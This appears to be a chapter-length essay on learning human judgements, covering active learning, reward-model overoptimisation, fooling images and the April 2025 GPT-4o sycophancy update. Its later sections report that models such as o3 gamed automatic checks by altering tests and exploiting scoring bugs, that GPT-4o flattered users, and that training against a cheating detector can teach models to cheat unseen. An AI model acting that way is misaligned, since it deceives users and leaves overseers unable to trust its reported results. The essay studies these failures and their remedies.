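This saving depends on having a short list of candidate rules. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, a system can distinguish between at most $2^q$ rules. If the owner might want to keep any combination of files, there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, and the assistant has to ask about every file. Maxwell's procedure avoids this by considering only "reasonable" rules, so it still relies on an inductive bias to select them.

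### What the example takes for granted

Suppose the owner doesn't care about age and wants to keep only her photographs. The ten questions would still produce a cut-off, because each one concerns a file in the range still in doubt, so at least one cut-off fits whatever she answers. The assistant would finish with the wrong rule and no sign of the mistake. Random questions would probably have exposed it, because she would soon have kept an old photograph and given up a newer spreadsheet, and no cut-off fits both answers.

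Her answers also have to be right. If she answers each question wrongly 5% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A mistake on the first question sends the search to the wrong half of the list, and all later questions come from that half. Asking each question several times would help with careless slips, but not with a mistake she makes consistently.

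Finally, the system must be able to construct the disputed cases. That is easy with files already on the laptop. It is harder to discover that she would object to an assistant switching off its own activity record. Unless a candidate rule takes the record into account, all the rules will give the same answer about such a case, and the system will have no reason to ask her about it. Even with such a rule, the system still has to describe the case realistically enough for her to judge it.

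### Wind before brains

A system can also have too many questions. Soares imagines one that has learned from examples of happy people and now asks about whatever the examples left open. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the labels don't contain that information. If the examples leave 1,000 features open and the system asks about them in random order, it will take about 500 questions on average to reach the one about brains.

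Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or finding some other compact way to tell which ambiguities matter. He also points out that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the information to deduce that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty would be getting it to use that information correctly. Language models have probably made this easier since he wrote in 2015, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing would likely put brains near the top of its list.

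Background knowledge about the subject helps in ordinary supervised learning as well as in learning human judgements. Somebody who builds a tank detector, for example, benefits from knowing that the weather is irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a tank. Using a model of humans to choose the questions draws on background knowledge in the same way, with people as the subject, although it sounds like Steiner's idea of a special method.

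Some researchers would rather have a human supervisor watch the system, question it and choose some of the feedback. A supervisor who noticed the system asking about wind could bring up brains. A defender of active learning can reply that a sufficiently advanced system would find the weaknesses in its own models better than people could. That may be true of weaknesses in predicting facts, but it is less clear for features that only people know to be important.

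### Cows in the desert

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method from image recognition that is close to a working version of Maxwell's procedure. In the paper's running example, all the labelled photographs show either cows on grass or camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background would both label these photographs perfectly. Ordinary training produces only one classifier, which may be the wrong one.

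DivDis trains a network with two or more final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every head must predict the labels of the labelled photographs. The method also uses unlabelled photographs from the new setting, where it penalises the heads if their answers are statistically related. The penalty for a pair of heads is their mutual information,

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

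where $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled photographs on which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each head separately.

Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. If both heads classify by the animal, $I$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If one head classifies by the animal and the other always gives the opposite answer, $I$ is also 0.69. If one classifies by the animal and the other by the background, $I$ is 0. The penalty therefore favours heads that use different features, whereas a simple reward for disagreement could produce a head that reverses the other's answers.

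The system then picks the photographs on which the heads differ most, has people label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds, after removing every training photograph in which the background did not match the bird. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks trained independently. Well-chosen questions are of little use if all the candidates have learned the same wrong rule. In this test, using labels to pick the better of two independent networks gave only 36.0%.

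DivDis was 90.4% accurate on images of possible tumours from a hospital absent from the labelled data, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods. On photographs of faces, DivDis scored 55.0% and a competing method scored 81.1% when the developers could tune both with extra labels that marked the relevant groups. Without those labels, the competing method fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

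These results support the same-problem view, since the method doesn't depend on what the labels describe. Lee and colleagues also used it on text. But DivDis selects its questions from existing photographs instead of constructing them, so the unlabelled collection has to include some cows in the desert. A developer with millions of unlabelled logs may well have some that separate the candidate rules, but the logs can't include behaviour that no system has yet shown.

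Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, has proposed a related approach called concept extrapolation. It applies the same method to image categories and human values. Success with images would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that people can answer the corresponding questions about values.

### Tests on human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already used active learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, their work with simulated robots and Atari games. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. For example, if the models give the first clip in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the average is 50%,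 the same as if all three had predicted 50%. The spread shows that the models have learned different things, which the average hides.

To test whether selecting pairs by disagreement helped, the team ran the same tasks with randomly chosen pairs and simulated labels. They acknowledge that selecting by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, but Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, read the results as an improvement in about three quarters of them.

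Gleave and Irving then tried active learning on a language model, using comparisons that people had made between summaries of Reddit posts. Their system chose 4,096 comparisons, each time taking the most promising of 16 candidates. They tried three ways of choosing, and none was significantly better than picking at random.

Gleave and Irving offer two explanations. If the system asks about the comparisons it is least sure of, it tends to pick ones that people would disagree on, and a single answer to such a question carries little information. Choosing comparisons on which several models disagree should avoid this problem, but disagreement was a poor guide to where the models were wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two put all the cases in the same order. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because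 they all started from the same language model. DivDis addresses this weakness by training its heads to make different predictions. Gleave and Irving also note that their test may understate the benefit of active learning, since a system that wrote new pairs of summaries, as Maxwell's would, might find more informative questions.

Later results are mixed. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people answered questions about movement through a maze. When their answers were pooled, random selection scored 122.5 and selection by disagreement 122.6, while three other selection rules scored between 103 and 107. However, selection by disagreement beat random selection when there were far more questions to choose from. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a much larger gain, with active selection matching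 ordinary training while using 21% of the labels.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results differ. The team had 30 language models answer each prompt, used various rules to choose two of the replies, and asked another language model which was better. They used these comparisons both to fine-tune a system directly and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

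| How the two replies were chosen | Fine-tuned system, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| A probable best reply and a probable worst one | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Of these rules, asking about the most uncertain pair is closest to Maxwell's procedure. It did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and its 1.9-point advantage for reward models was just below what Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. The two successful rules favoured pairs in which one reply was probably much better, so the answer was often fairly predictable, and the models apparently learned more from these clear comparisons than from close ones.

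Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend almost the opposite. Suppose the estimated difference between two replies is 3, give or take 2, and between two others it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear, so they would ask about the second pair. They report that this method needs fewer labels than existing active methods. They aim to predict the winner of every pair, however close, and their theory assumes that the right rule is among the candidates. Melikidze and colleagues were trying to produce a better system, for which close calls may not matter much.

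Even choosing pairs of replies with large score gaps doesn't reliably help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selected uncertain prompts and then the pairs of replies whose scores differed most. It used these pairs to train models of up to 7 billion weights by direct preference optimisation, with automated judges in place of people. The gain in win rate over random selection was negligible, and each round took about 20 times as long. Selection did protect one of the weaker models from occasional collapses in its general abilities. All the replies to a prompt came from the model in training, so large gaps may have been rarer than among replies from 30 different models.

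In *LEMUR* (2026), which used simulated robots, choosing the most uncertain questions gave a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that choosing uncertain cases was consistently better than random selection for training models that check the individual steps of a solution. A step is usually either right or wrong, so people are less likely to disagree about an uncertain case.

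These studies tested different things, so we can't fairly conclude that active learning works for images and fails for preferences. Lee and colleagues designed their hardest tests so that two rules fitted the labels perfectly but gave different answers for some of the unlabelled photographs. Gleave and Irving mainly measured accuracy on more comparisons from the same source as the training data. A closer equivalent to Lee and colleagues' tests would be to train a reward model on comparisons in which the longer reply always wins, then count how many questions about good short replies it takes to correct the model.

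### Questions that people answer badly

Steiner pointed out that people are subject to distribution shift too. Active learning makes this more serious because it seeks out unusual cases. Suppose a labeller is right about 95% of everyday cases but only 60% of very strange ones, and 1% of cases are very strange. About 95% of her answers will be right if the system asks about a random sample, but only 60% will be if it asks only about the very strange cases. In Steiner's worst case, the questions the system is most uncertain about gradually become the ones people find hardest, while the system still treats their answers as strong evidence.

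Wei Dai, who has written extensively about AI safety, made a broader version of this objection. He asked why researchers expect machine-learning systems to fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, but don't expect the same of human values. He suspected that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations. Very persuasive but wrong arguments could mislead people much as doctored photographs mislead classifiers, and he saw cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples.

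One reply was that people can reason explicitly and often notice when a case is strange. Such reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubted that this would be enough protection against much stronger pressure.

Maxwell replied to Steiner that strange moral cases were another example of distribution shift, since moral theories that agree about everyday life and diverge at the extremes are like different curves through the same points. He also thought that some people were trustworthy enough. If no human can be trusted to act, he argued, nobody can be trusted to build the AI system either, and there is no hope of success.

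The first part is right about the form of the problem, but it doesn't show that the remedy works. When a model can't judge a case reliably, active learning refers it to a person. If she can't judge it reliably either, there is nobody better to consult. The second part is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect judges. However, trusting a decent person to act, with time to think and people to consult, is different from trusting her quick answers to a series of bizarre hypothetical cases.

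Active learning can give people time to answer more carefully. A thousand labels at 30 seconds each take a little over eight hours. If ten questions are enough, a labeller could spend 50 minutes on each in the same total time, long enough to look things up, hear both sides or try restoring a file from the new backup software. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that a good selection rule may need to consider a question's simplicity and cost as well as how uncertain the answer is. A system could use such a rule to avoid questions that people answer badly, but it would then learn nothing about those cases.

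Maxwell went further and claimed that active learning could take a system from predicting people's labels to giving answers they wish they had thought of themselves. This would be better-than-label generalisation, but the procedure keeps whichever rule predicts the answers people actually give. In Christiano's example of the secret merger, the honest answer differs from what a person would say, so Maxwell's procedure would ask a person about this case. If she knew nothing about the merger, her answer would make the system discard the honest rule.

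Active learning doesn't help when rival explanations of what someone wants predict the same answer to every question, because the system has no disputed case to ask about. It can improve on people's first answers only if somebody can find a better answer with more effort. For example, a hospital can prioritise biopsies for patients whose scans its candidate classifiers disagree about. But if a labeller's careful answers conflict with each other, choosing the question well won't determine which answer the system should learn from.

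## Training an AI system against the learned judgement

Developers mostly build reward models to change what an AI system does, whereas a hospital can use a tumour classifier for years without changing which tumours its patients develop. They do this in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the system writes n replies to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the system writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

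Either way, a few mistakes by the reward model can do damage out of proportion to their number. Suppose a laptop assistant draws up 100 plans for freeing disk space. The reward model scores 99 of them correctly, at between 0 and 1, but gives a 3 to a plan that would wreck the owner's files. This is only one mistake in 100 if the owner just wants to sort the plans into good and bad, but if the assistant carries out the plan with the highest score, it will wreck the files.

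### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would have required a very large number of human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, the "proxies", with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's replies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

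They measured how far optimisation had moved the system by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the optimised system and the starting model give reply $y$. Suppose the starting model asks for permission in half of its replies and the optimised one does so in 90%. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. For best-of-n selection it depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. That is about 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000.

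Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the divergence. With best-of-n selection, they found that the improvement in true quality over the starting model closely follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the improvement in quality is 0.75 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, falls to 0.75 at $d = 3$, and is back to zero at $d = 4$. The proxy's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would see steady progress. Choosing the best of about 147 replies corresponds to $d = 2$, and choosing the best of about 24 million corresponds to $d = 4$.

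The team chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Few developers would generate 24 million replies, but reinforcement learning can move a system much further from its starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, and quality tends to rise and fall more slowly with distance.

Some of the gap between score and quality is noise. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better, on average. Selecting replies by score still improves quality, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike the ones the proxy learned from, such as answers longer than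 any in its training data. This is distribution shift again, but here the optimisation causes the shift and pushes towards replies that the proxy overrates.

Larger proxies and more labels improved the results. Making the language model five times as large didn't noticeably increase overoptimisation. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes how win rates change with $d$ in these methods.

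### Pictures that fool a classifier

Goodfellow's search for the perfect "airplane" had a real precedent. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with simple computer-generated patterns, changed them at random, and kept each change that raised a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a given object, such as a starfish. After 5,000 rounds, a network trained on ImageNet had a median confidence of about 88% in the resulting pictures, similar to its confidence in real photographs. Its confidence in many of them was at least 99.99%, yet people who didn't know the intended answer would not have recognised the object.

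The "starfish" picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea, and the "baseball" picture had red stitching on a white background. A network can separate baseballs from 999 other categories by the features that distinguish them, without learning what a whole baseball looks like. Many of the pictures repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly.

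This is overoptimisation in a task that doesn't involve judging conduct. The search moved into a region where the network had no labelled examples, so its confidence there had little to do with what people would see.

### What test accuracy no longer guarantees

If a classifier gets 99% of held-out photographs right, a developer can expect roughly the same accuracy on new photographs from the same source. If a reward model gets 99% of held-out human judgements right, the developer can infer much less about how a system trained to score highly on it will behave.

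Suppose once in 100,000 replies, the laptop assistant proposes to delete the owner's photographs along with every trace that they existed. The true value of this plan is −10, but the reward model scores it 10. It correctly scores all other plans 0. Its average error is $20/100{,}000$, or 0.0002, and a test on 10,000 of the assistant's replies has about a 90% chance of not including the bad plan. But an assistant that fully maximises the score will propose that plan every time.

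Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that a reward model's low error on its training data does not guarantee good behaviour from a system optimised against it. Average error weights each case by how often it occurs in the data, and optimisation changes how often each case occurs. In the example, the bad plan goes from 0.001% of replies to 100%. A developer could rule it out by showing that the average error is below 0.0002, but ruling out a plan ten times rarer would require an average error below 0.00002.

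The error can look ordinary. In a simple example from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a reward function is slightly wrong about which things people want for their own sake and which they want as a means, and a system that optimises it does very badly by their real goals. The laptop's owner may want free space mainly to store more photographs. A reward model that treats free space as good in itself would usually match her judgements, but an assistant that maximised the model's score could delete the photographs she already has.

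A public benchmark provides even less assurance than a test on the system's own replies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only replies from the system being trained, which may differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

A reward model can also be better than its accuracy suggests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that, for a simplified kind of model, some errors do no harm. For example, a reward model may score a poor reply too low, but training would usually have made that reply rarer anyway. Some errors even help. Suppose a mediocre reply is common and an excellent one is rare. With correct scores, training can push the system towards the mediocre reply and leave it stuck there for a long time. If the reward model scores the mediocre reply too low,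 the system may reach the excellent one sooner.

Shang and colleagues also prove that, for a limited period of training, errors on very rare replies have little effect because the system seldom produces those replies. The assistant might therefore train for a long time before it started deleting photographs. This helps explain why imperfect reward models are useful in practice, but it is less reassuring about longer or more intense training.

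Researchers designed new accuracy measures that ignore harmless errors. These usually predicted a trained system's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the prediction was sometimes still weak. How much harm an error does depends on the system in training and on the training method, so a developer can't measure a reward model's safety by studying the reward model alone. The same reasoning applies whether or not the scores represent judgements of conduct.

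### Limits on how far the system moves

The most common countermeasure is to keep the system close to its starting point. The developer subtracts $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the average score, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The system that does best on this combined measure gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reply's score. In the example of the deleted photographs, a weak penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ hardly helps, and the assistant proposes the bad plan 99.98% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ the figure is 18%, and with $\lambda = 2$ it is 0.15%. Even the last is nearly 150 times the original rate. The penalty also can't distinguish a bad plan from a brilliant one. If an equally rare plan really deserved its score of 10, the penalty would suppress it just as much.

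In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

If the penalty mainly determines when to stop, a developer needs to know how far is safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of labelled data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they find that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

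$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Raising $K$ helps until it reaches about $\log M$, which is as much optimisation as the labels can support. $\log M$ is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. According to the formula, 500 times as many labels would roughly double the useful KL limit and raise the achievable improvement by only 40%.

The proof behind this formula treats the quality of each reply as independent of every other, so a label on one reply gives no information about replies that nobody compared. This leaves out generalisation, the main reason to train a reward model. But the formula fitted experiments with real reward models, which do generalise. Aouad and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion weights on labels from a 70-billion-weight reward model, and the predicted dependence on $M$ held even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. A formula using $\log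 M$ instead of its square root fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact shape is uncertain, and nobody has yet checked the formula with human labels.

### Several reward models and fresh labels

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of such ensembles. The developer can average the scores or, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes, use the lowest score or penalise replies on which the models disagree. If three reward models score the bad plan 10, 1 and 0, the average is 3.7 and the lowest score is 0. If all three score it 10, none of these methods helps.

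Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better if their members came from separate pre-training runs than if they differed only in fine-tuning, but even the more varied ensembles had weaknesses that all their members shared. Gleave and Irving had suspected that their own models varied too little, because the models' disagreement was a poor guide to error.

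Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain how much shared errors matter. If $J$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging five uncorrelated models cuts the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the correlation between models is 0.5, averaging five cuts it only to 60%, and averaging a hundred still leaves just over half, about as much as averaging two independent models would.

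Disagreement among the reward models doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every model scores a reply 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the models were accurate and the reply were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, the scores alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a check that doesn't use the reward models.

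Image classifiers share errors in the same way. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs, their search still found pictures that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

Fresh labels provide the outside evidence that ensembles lack. The developer optimises for a while, has people compare the system's new replies, trains a new reward model on the results and continues. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If the system covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and a new reward model works as well each time as the first one did, true quality rises by an extra

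$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

If $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 8$ (again, invented values), quality ends up 0.3 below its starting level with a single reward model and 5.2 above it with four rounds. This is an extrapolation from their formula, and they didn't test it.

Fresh labels also solve a problem with active learning, where it is hard to construct informative cases that nobody has thought of. Optimising against a reward model produces many of the cases the reward model gets wrong, so people only have to label them. Labellers still have to recognise what is wrong with the new replies, and training on human approval can make that harder.

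Nguyen and colleagues tried the same remedy by retraining classifiers with the fooling pictures as an extra category. For a network that classified handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because the search found new fooling pictures each time. For the ImageNet network, a single round reduced the median confidence in new fooling pictures from 88% to 12%. Some of that gain probably came from the network recognising the pictures' style. People had bred 70 recognisable pictures with a similar program, and the retrained network put 45 of them in the fooling category too.

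### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

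OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply a score of 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.86 to 0.64. With the same scores but weights of 40% and 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58.

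The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the figures look good.

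The GPT-4o case only partly matches what Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, the proxy's score rose while the score from the source of the labels fell. If that had happened with GPT-4o, the users who tried it would probably have disliked it. They seemed to like it, so the score used in training may have predicted people's ratings quite well.

Gao and colleagues mention a second source of overoptimisation, a mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which their experiments leave out. That mismatch looks closer to what went wrong with GPT-4o. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A better reward model could have made the problem worse by predicting more accurately which flattering replies would earn a thumbs-up.

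Optimisation still mattered, because training made flattering replies more common in a very widely used product. But the same thing could happen to an app that generates pictures and trains on users' likes, if users tire of the pictures they like at first sight.

### Scores with no human judge

Overoptimisation also occurs when a computer program does the scoring, which suggests that it doesn't come from something peculiar to human judgement. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes giving models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Some models tried to get high scores by altering the tests, exploiting errors in the scoring code or finding an existing answer instead of solving the problem.

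An early version of OpenAI's o3 model did this in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program in the second collection, though those tasks were also harder. Other evaluations have since found similar behaviour across many kinds of task, particularly in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

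The models earned no reward in METR's tests, so their behaviour only suggests what they learned in earlier training. METR thinks this training probably used similar automatic scoring. Fooling pictures, overoptimised replies and altered tests have little in common in their labels, but all involve a search for high scores on an imperfect measure, which points to optimisation as the cause.

Whether the measure is a written program or a learned reward model does affect how a developer can repair it. METR suggests correcting the scoring program when a model finds a loophole in it. A programmer can often work out the correction by reading the code, because the task has a clear specification. Nobody can write down the complete rule for desirable behaviour, or for recognising a baseball, so the developer of a reward model or a baseball classifier has to add labels and hope that they generalise.

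Maxwell excluded this problem when he limited his claim to supervised learning. The obvious reply is that developers teach models to judge behaviour in order to influence it, and a reward model is nearly useless for that unless someone uses it to select or train something.

A partial exception is a classifier used only to monitor a finished system and alert a person to undesired behaviour. This is much closer to sorting photographs, provided the developer doesn't train the system to avoid the alerts. But even cautious developers may apply some optimisation unintentionally. If they train 20 versions of an assistant and release the one with the fewest alerts, that is best-of-20 selection, and part of the chosen version's advantage may come from faults the monitor misses.

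### Recognising bad conduct and avoiding it

A system that judges behaviour perfectly may not act on its judgements. A language model can both answer questions about whether an action is desirable and choose actions itself. Training that rewards high scores may change the model's choices while leaving its answers much the same.

In METR's tests, for example, o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task. When the testers then asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" in all ten trials. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match what the user wanted, so it didn't always classify its own cheating as cheating.

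On one task, telling o3 to solve it as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences. METR notes that models might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. That would explain some of the behaviour, but it is harder to reconcile with o3's ten answers of "no". However, o3 gave those answers after the fact, so they show only that it could make the judgement when asked, not that the judgement played any part in choosing the plan.

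This distinction is central to a dispute over whether language models have made alignment look easier. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, should change their views because of these models. GPT-4 seemed to follow people's instructions and stay within moral limits fairly well. If developers can consult a model whose judgements are close to people's, then specifying what people value is easier than much of the earlier literature suggested.

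Unlike the simple happiness recogniser Soares described, a current language model would almost certainly classify a crowd of tiny smiling machines as no substitute for happy people, and nobody had to label such machines "worthless" to get that result. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued that human values are easy for AI systems to learn. Delphi's results support this for everyday verdicts, since it did well even when its developers used only 0.1% of their 1.7 million training judgements.

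The usual answer is that people who feared misaligned AI always expected a very capable system to know what humans value, and worried that it would pursue something else. On this view, o3's answers are what one should expect from a system that understands the user's intention but doesn't act on it.

That answer is a fair reply to many popular versions of the argument, but it doesn't address part of Barnett's. His claim is about how hard it is to specify human values in a form that developers can use, and he says he isn't accusing MIRI of thinking that AI systems would fail to understand those values. His claim could be right even if making a system care about them remains difficult.

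A stronger objection is that a specification of human values may be accurate enough to answer questions but too inaccurate for developers to maximise. GPT-4's good verdicts are mostly answers to questions that people happened to ask. If developers train another system to get the highest possible ratings from GPT-4, training will favour actions that GPT-4 overrates, just as the language models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues produced replies that the proxy overrated.

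The most obvious way to turn a model's understanding into better behaviour is to have one model detect cheating and train another to avoid detection. METR warns that this may teach the second model to cheat in ways the first can't see, and says that OpenAI has found this happening in some cases. If obvious cheating disappeared after such training, METR would want to look more carefully for subtle cheating before concluding that the problem was gone.
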